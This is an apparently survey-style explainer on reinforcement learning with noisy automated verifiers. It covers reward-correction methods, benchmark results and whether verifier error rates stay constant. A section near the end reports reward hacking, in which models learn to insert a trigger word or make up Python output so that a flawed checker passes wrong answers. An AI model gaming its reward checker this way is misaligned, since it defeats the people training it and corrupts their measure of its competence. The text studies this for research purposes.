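Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a backward correction, which needs both error rates, and a forward correction, which needs only e₊. One rate can be enough if each pass gets a weight of e₊ and each fail a weight of e₊ − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 here. Right answers, which pass 80% of the time, then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong answers, which pass 10% of the time, average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. A different e₋ would change the −0.7 but not the zero. Adding a constant to every reward does not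 change the average update, so only the gap of 0.7 between right and wrong answers matters. The average update therefore has the same direction as with true verdicts and is 0.7 times as long.

The raw verdicts have this property too. Right answers average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, again a difference of 0.7, and using the raw verdicts doesn't require knowing either error rate. With constant error rates, all three versions give updates in the same direction on average and differ only in step size and variance. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the correction of Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate.

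### Measured gains

El Mansouri and colleagues tested backward correction with the error rates from the example. They added random errors to true verdicts and trained small models on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

| Model and dataset | True verdicts | Noisy verdicts | Noisy verdicts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
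| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |

The correction helped every time. In the second row, it did better than training on the true verdicts, a result El Mansouri and colleagues attribute to a regularizing effect.

Chance may also have affected the results. In another test, they corrected the rewards and then divided them by their own standard deviation, which is mathematically the same as not correcting them. Accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 76.5% without correction. They interpret the drop as evidence that their method also needs its adjusted standard deviation, but because the two methods are equivalent, the gap more likely reflects variation between training runs.

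With real reward models as checkers, correction raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. The largest gain came with a checker that passed an estimated 2% of wrong answers and failed 39% of right ones. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated these rates on held-out problems, making the wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. A model's own mistakes may be harder to spot, which would make e₋, the share of wrong answers passed, higher than estimated.

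Cai and colleagues estimate e₊ during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Do the error rates stay constant?

Some evidence suggests that a constant rate can be a workable approximation. Methods that assume a constant rate produced the gains with real checkers. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, weak unit tests accepted some wrong programs, but the share of false positives did not grow over 800 training steps, and accuracy on new problems barely changed.

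Other measurements show that error rates differ widely between questions. Rule-based checkers recognize an average of 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. A language model that judged answers without a reference solution rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 32% to 83% with the strength of the model it was judging. These figures come from fixed sets of answers, so they do not show how the rates change during training.

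When the reference answer is wrong, every correct answer fails and only wrong answers that match the reference can pass. For that question, 1 − e₊ − e₋ is zero or negative, so training on the verdicts either teaches the model nothing or pushes it toward the wrong answer. A correction that multiplies every question's signal by the same positive number cannot fix this.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested such errors by replacing half of the reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Even with the true noise rates, the forward correction of Cai and colleagues was no more reliable than plain GRPO. All the methods they tried scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. They also trained models to write database queries on 600 real examples, 62% of which contained annotation errors. Forward correction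 again gave no consistent improvement, and it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below training on corrected data.

Completely random errors do less damage to some models. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studied training with flipped rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a math test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

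### Answers that exploit the checker

A model's own behavior can also change the error rates. During reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers and can learn to write ones that the checker wrongly passes. In the clinic, by contrast, a patient's test result does not depend on the model's prediction.

Suppose the example checker passes every answer that contains a certain phrase, and at first 10% of the model's wrong answers contain it. If the model learns to use the phrase every time, every answer passes and e₋ rises to 1. The program still uses 10% for e₋, so the average corrected reward is 1.29. A model that was always right and never used the phrase would average 1. The correction was unbiased for the original model's answers, but it now gives a higher score to a model that may be wrong every time.

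Egashira and colleagues produced this effect in arithmetic tasks by making the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it to valid reasoning, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. When the checker instead accepted wrong answers close to the true value, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, leaving little training signal because almost every answer passed.

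False negatives were less harmful than false positives. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

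Gupta and Joshi found no study that tested either correction against false positives that a model could learn to exploit. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

### Which verdicts were wrong

As in the clinic, the error rates do not show which of the checker's verdicts are wrong. If the model answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time, the example checker would pass 135 of 1,000 answers. Of these, 95 (70%) would be wrong, but all 135 would get the same reward of 1.29.

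A system called TinyV finds some of the wrong verdicts by passing the answers rejected by a rule-based checker to a small language model, which can overturn the rejection. Gupta and Joshi report that this improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. TinyV does not recheck answers that passed, so in the example the 95 wrong answers would keep their reward.
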